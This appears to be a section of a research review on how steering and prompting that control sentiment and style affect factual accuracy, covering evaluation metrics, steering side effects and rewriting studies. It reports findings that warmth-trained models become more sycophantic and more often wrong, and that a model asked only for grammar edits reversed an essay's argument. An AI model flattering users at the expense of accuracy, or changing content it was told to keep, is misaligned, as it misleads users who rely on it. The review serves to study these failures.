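Apart from the hand count and the ratings by GPT-5 mini, the evidence about quality comes from automatic scores that don't check facts. ROUGE measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. If the reference is "Critics panned the new stout from Munich", the false summary "Critics praised the new stout from Munich" shares six of its seven words and gets a ROUGE-1 score of 0.86. The accurate summary "Reviewers disliked the latest dark beer from Munich" gets only 0.40. *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026) cites earlier work showing that a summary can resemble its reference while contradicting the source.

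The reference can also be wrong. The method in *PrefixNLI* (2025) made summaries more faithful but lowered their ROUGE score on XSum, a collection of news summaries. The paper attributes the drop to XSum's references, because an earlier analysis had found factual inconsistencies in over 70% of them.

BERTScore compares words using a language model's vectors for them in context, so synonyms can count as close matches. It still measures similarity to a reference, so a summary with a different tone or vocabulary can score lower without being less accurate. In the ratings above, raising the strength from 0 to 1 barely changed faithfulness, but BERTScore fell from 0.60 to 0.54. Perplexity doesn't use the source or the reference, so a fluent false sentence can score as well as a true one. Perplexity and counts of repeated words help detect the second stage of failure, but they can miss the first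 completely.

### Steering and prompting together

Braun and colleagues found that prompting had almost no effect on these quality scores. Prompting gave weaker control than steering in small models and about the same control in large ones. Combining the two gave the strongest control. With a suitable prompt, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma reached average sentiment scores of about 0.5 and −0.5 at steering strengths of 0.5 and −0.5. Steering alone needed strengths of about 1.5 and −1.5 to reach the same scores. In the hand count, the Llama models had produced extra contradictions at those higher strengths.

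They conclude that the combination offers the best balance between control and quality at moderate strengths. That is plausible, but the hand count didn't include prompting, the combination or topic steering, so the conclusion depends mostly on scores that can miss invented facts. Prompts may be safer partly because they can state a condition. One of the positive prompts asked for favorable details "presented in the article", a restriction that a vector for positive sentiment doesn't include.

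The researchers also tried steering only some tokens, skipping any whose hidden state was already further towards the attribute than the average positive example. This reduced the damage to the text but also weakened the control.

### Accuracy when a model changes its manner

The largest recent measurement of factual accuracy concerns warmth, which is related to positive sentiment but not the same. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot responses in a warmer style while keeping their meaning and facts. They trained five models, ranging from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o, on the rewrites and then asked the models questions with known answers.

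The warm models gave wrong answers more often, by 7.43 percentage points on average. The increase was 8.6 points on medical questions and 4.9 on trivia, and it reached 11.9 points when the user also expressed sadness. Most of the models did as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a general loss of capability doesn't explain the errors. Training three of the models on cold, direct rewrites of the same responses left their error rates between 3 points higher and 13 points lower than before, so warmth itself seems to be the problem.

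Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people who write warmly also tend to avoid contradicting others, and that the models learned both. If so, this is another case of models learning a labeled attribute along with whatever accompanies it in the data, even though the rewrites were supposed to change only the style. Asking for warmth in a prompt had a smaller and less consistent effect.

Brevity can also reduce accuracy. In *Phare*, Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) asked 17 models questions based partly on satire and false stories. Telling the models to answer briefly made 11 of them significantly worse at resisting misinformation, by up to 20%. A short answer leaves little room to explain why a question's assumption is false. The cold style was also concise, so the loss of accuracy may depend on how short the answers have to be.

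Both studies test knowledge of the world rather than faithfulness to a source, and neither tests control of sentiment or topic. They also don't cover control codes or guidance by a classifier. The calculation at the start of this section shows that these two methods risk causing errors, but not how often they do.

### Changes in rewrites and summaries without a requested attribute

Measuring how much a control method changes a text requires knowing how much the model would change it without that method. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) asked four older models to summarize news interviews and Amazon reviews, without requesting a sentiment. A classifier gave 21.86% of the summaries a different sentiment label from the source. Among the review summaries, the most common change was from positive to neutral,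 and only 1.6% to 4.0%, depending on the model, switched between positive and negative.

A language model asked only to correct grammar can still change a text's argument. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave three models 86 student essays about self-driving cars, along with feedback from an expert. One student had written that the perks "do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku, asked only for grammar edits, wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which is nearly the opposite. Across the different kinds of edit, the models roughly doubled both positive and negative language. The feedback may have encouraged some of the changes, since it also covered claims and evidence, but the grammar prompt told the models not to change the content.

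Automatic checks can miss changes to a text's claims, especially when the style changes too. In *Same Change, Different Meaning*, Kaliutau (2026) altered how certain, frequent or precise one claim in each text was. Replacing "may cause" with "causes" would be one such change. Four AI judges then compared the texts with the originals. They wrongly approved the same altered sentence 23.3 to 60.0 percentage points more often when the surrounding prose had also changed. A short checklist of what to compare reduced these errors by 24.0 to 76.0 percentage points.

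Human judgment is also an imperfect standard. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) reports that annotators often disagree about whether a rewrite preserves the meaning. A reported rate of factual errors therefore depends partly on what the judges count as an error.

### Unrequested changes in other attributes

Control can also change attributes that the user didn't mention. Chang and colleagues found this for formality and reading difficulty in their rewriting experiments. Such changes were rare in Braun and colleagues' summaries. Steering sentiment had little effect on topic or readability until the text broke down, although steering towards toxic language made the summaries more negative.

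In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered Gemma and Qwen models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and had an AI judge score 67 behaviors, such as thoroughness and taking the initiative. Steering one behavior had a significant side effect on another in 33% to 50% of the tested pairs. Most of these effects were small. Raising the steering strength from the lowest usable level to the highest typically changed the other behavior's score by 0.20 to 0.25 on a scale from 1 to 4. Steering in random directions changed scores by only about 0.007.

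Some effects between pairs of behaviors reversed depending on which behavior was steered. In the smallest model, steering towards thoroughness made it admit uncertainty more often, but steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. The similarity between two steering vectors can't predict this difference, because it is the same in both directions. A single trade-off between elaborate and terse answers accounted for about 64% of the variation in the effects. Steering sentiment and topic may have fewer side effects than steering these behaviors, and a source document may also limit how much a summary can change, but the two studies differ in too many ways to tell whether either explanation is right.

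Prompting for one style can also change other properties of the text. In *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to adopt one of 13 styles and compared the responses with neutral ones of similar length. In everyday conversation, asking for a friendly response made the responses of six models noticeably less professional. With Llama 3.1 8B, the judge found the friendly response more professional than the neutral one in only 37.6% of 500 comparisons.

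Across all models and pairs of styles, 55.8% of the unrequested styles showed a statistically significant shift of at least 10 points from an even split. This figure includes changes that most users would expect, such as a friendly response also being more polite. The percentages measure how often the judge noticed a difference, not how large it was.

Cho and colleagues tried to undo selected side effects with extra prompting, steering and two kinds of training. These methods often restored the affected style but weakened the requested one. The same words can make a response both friendlier and less professional, so removing them changes both qualities.
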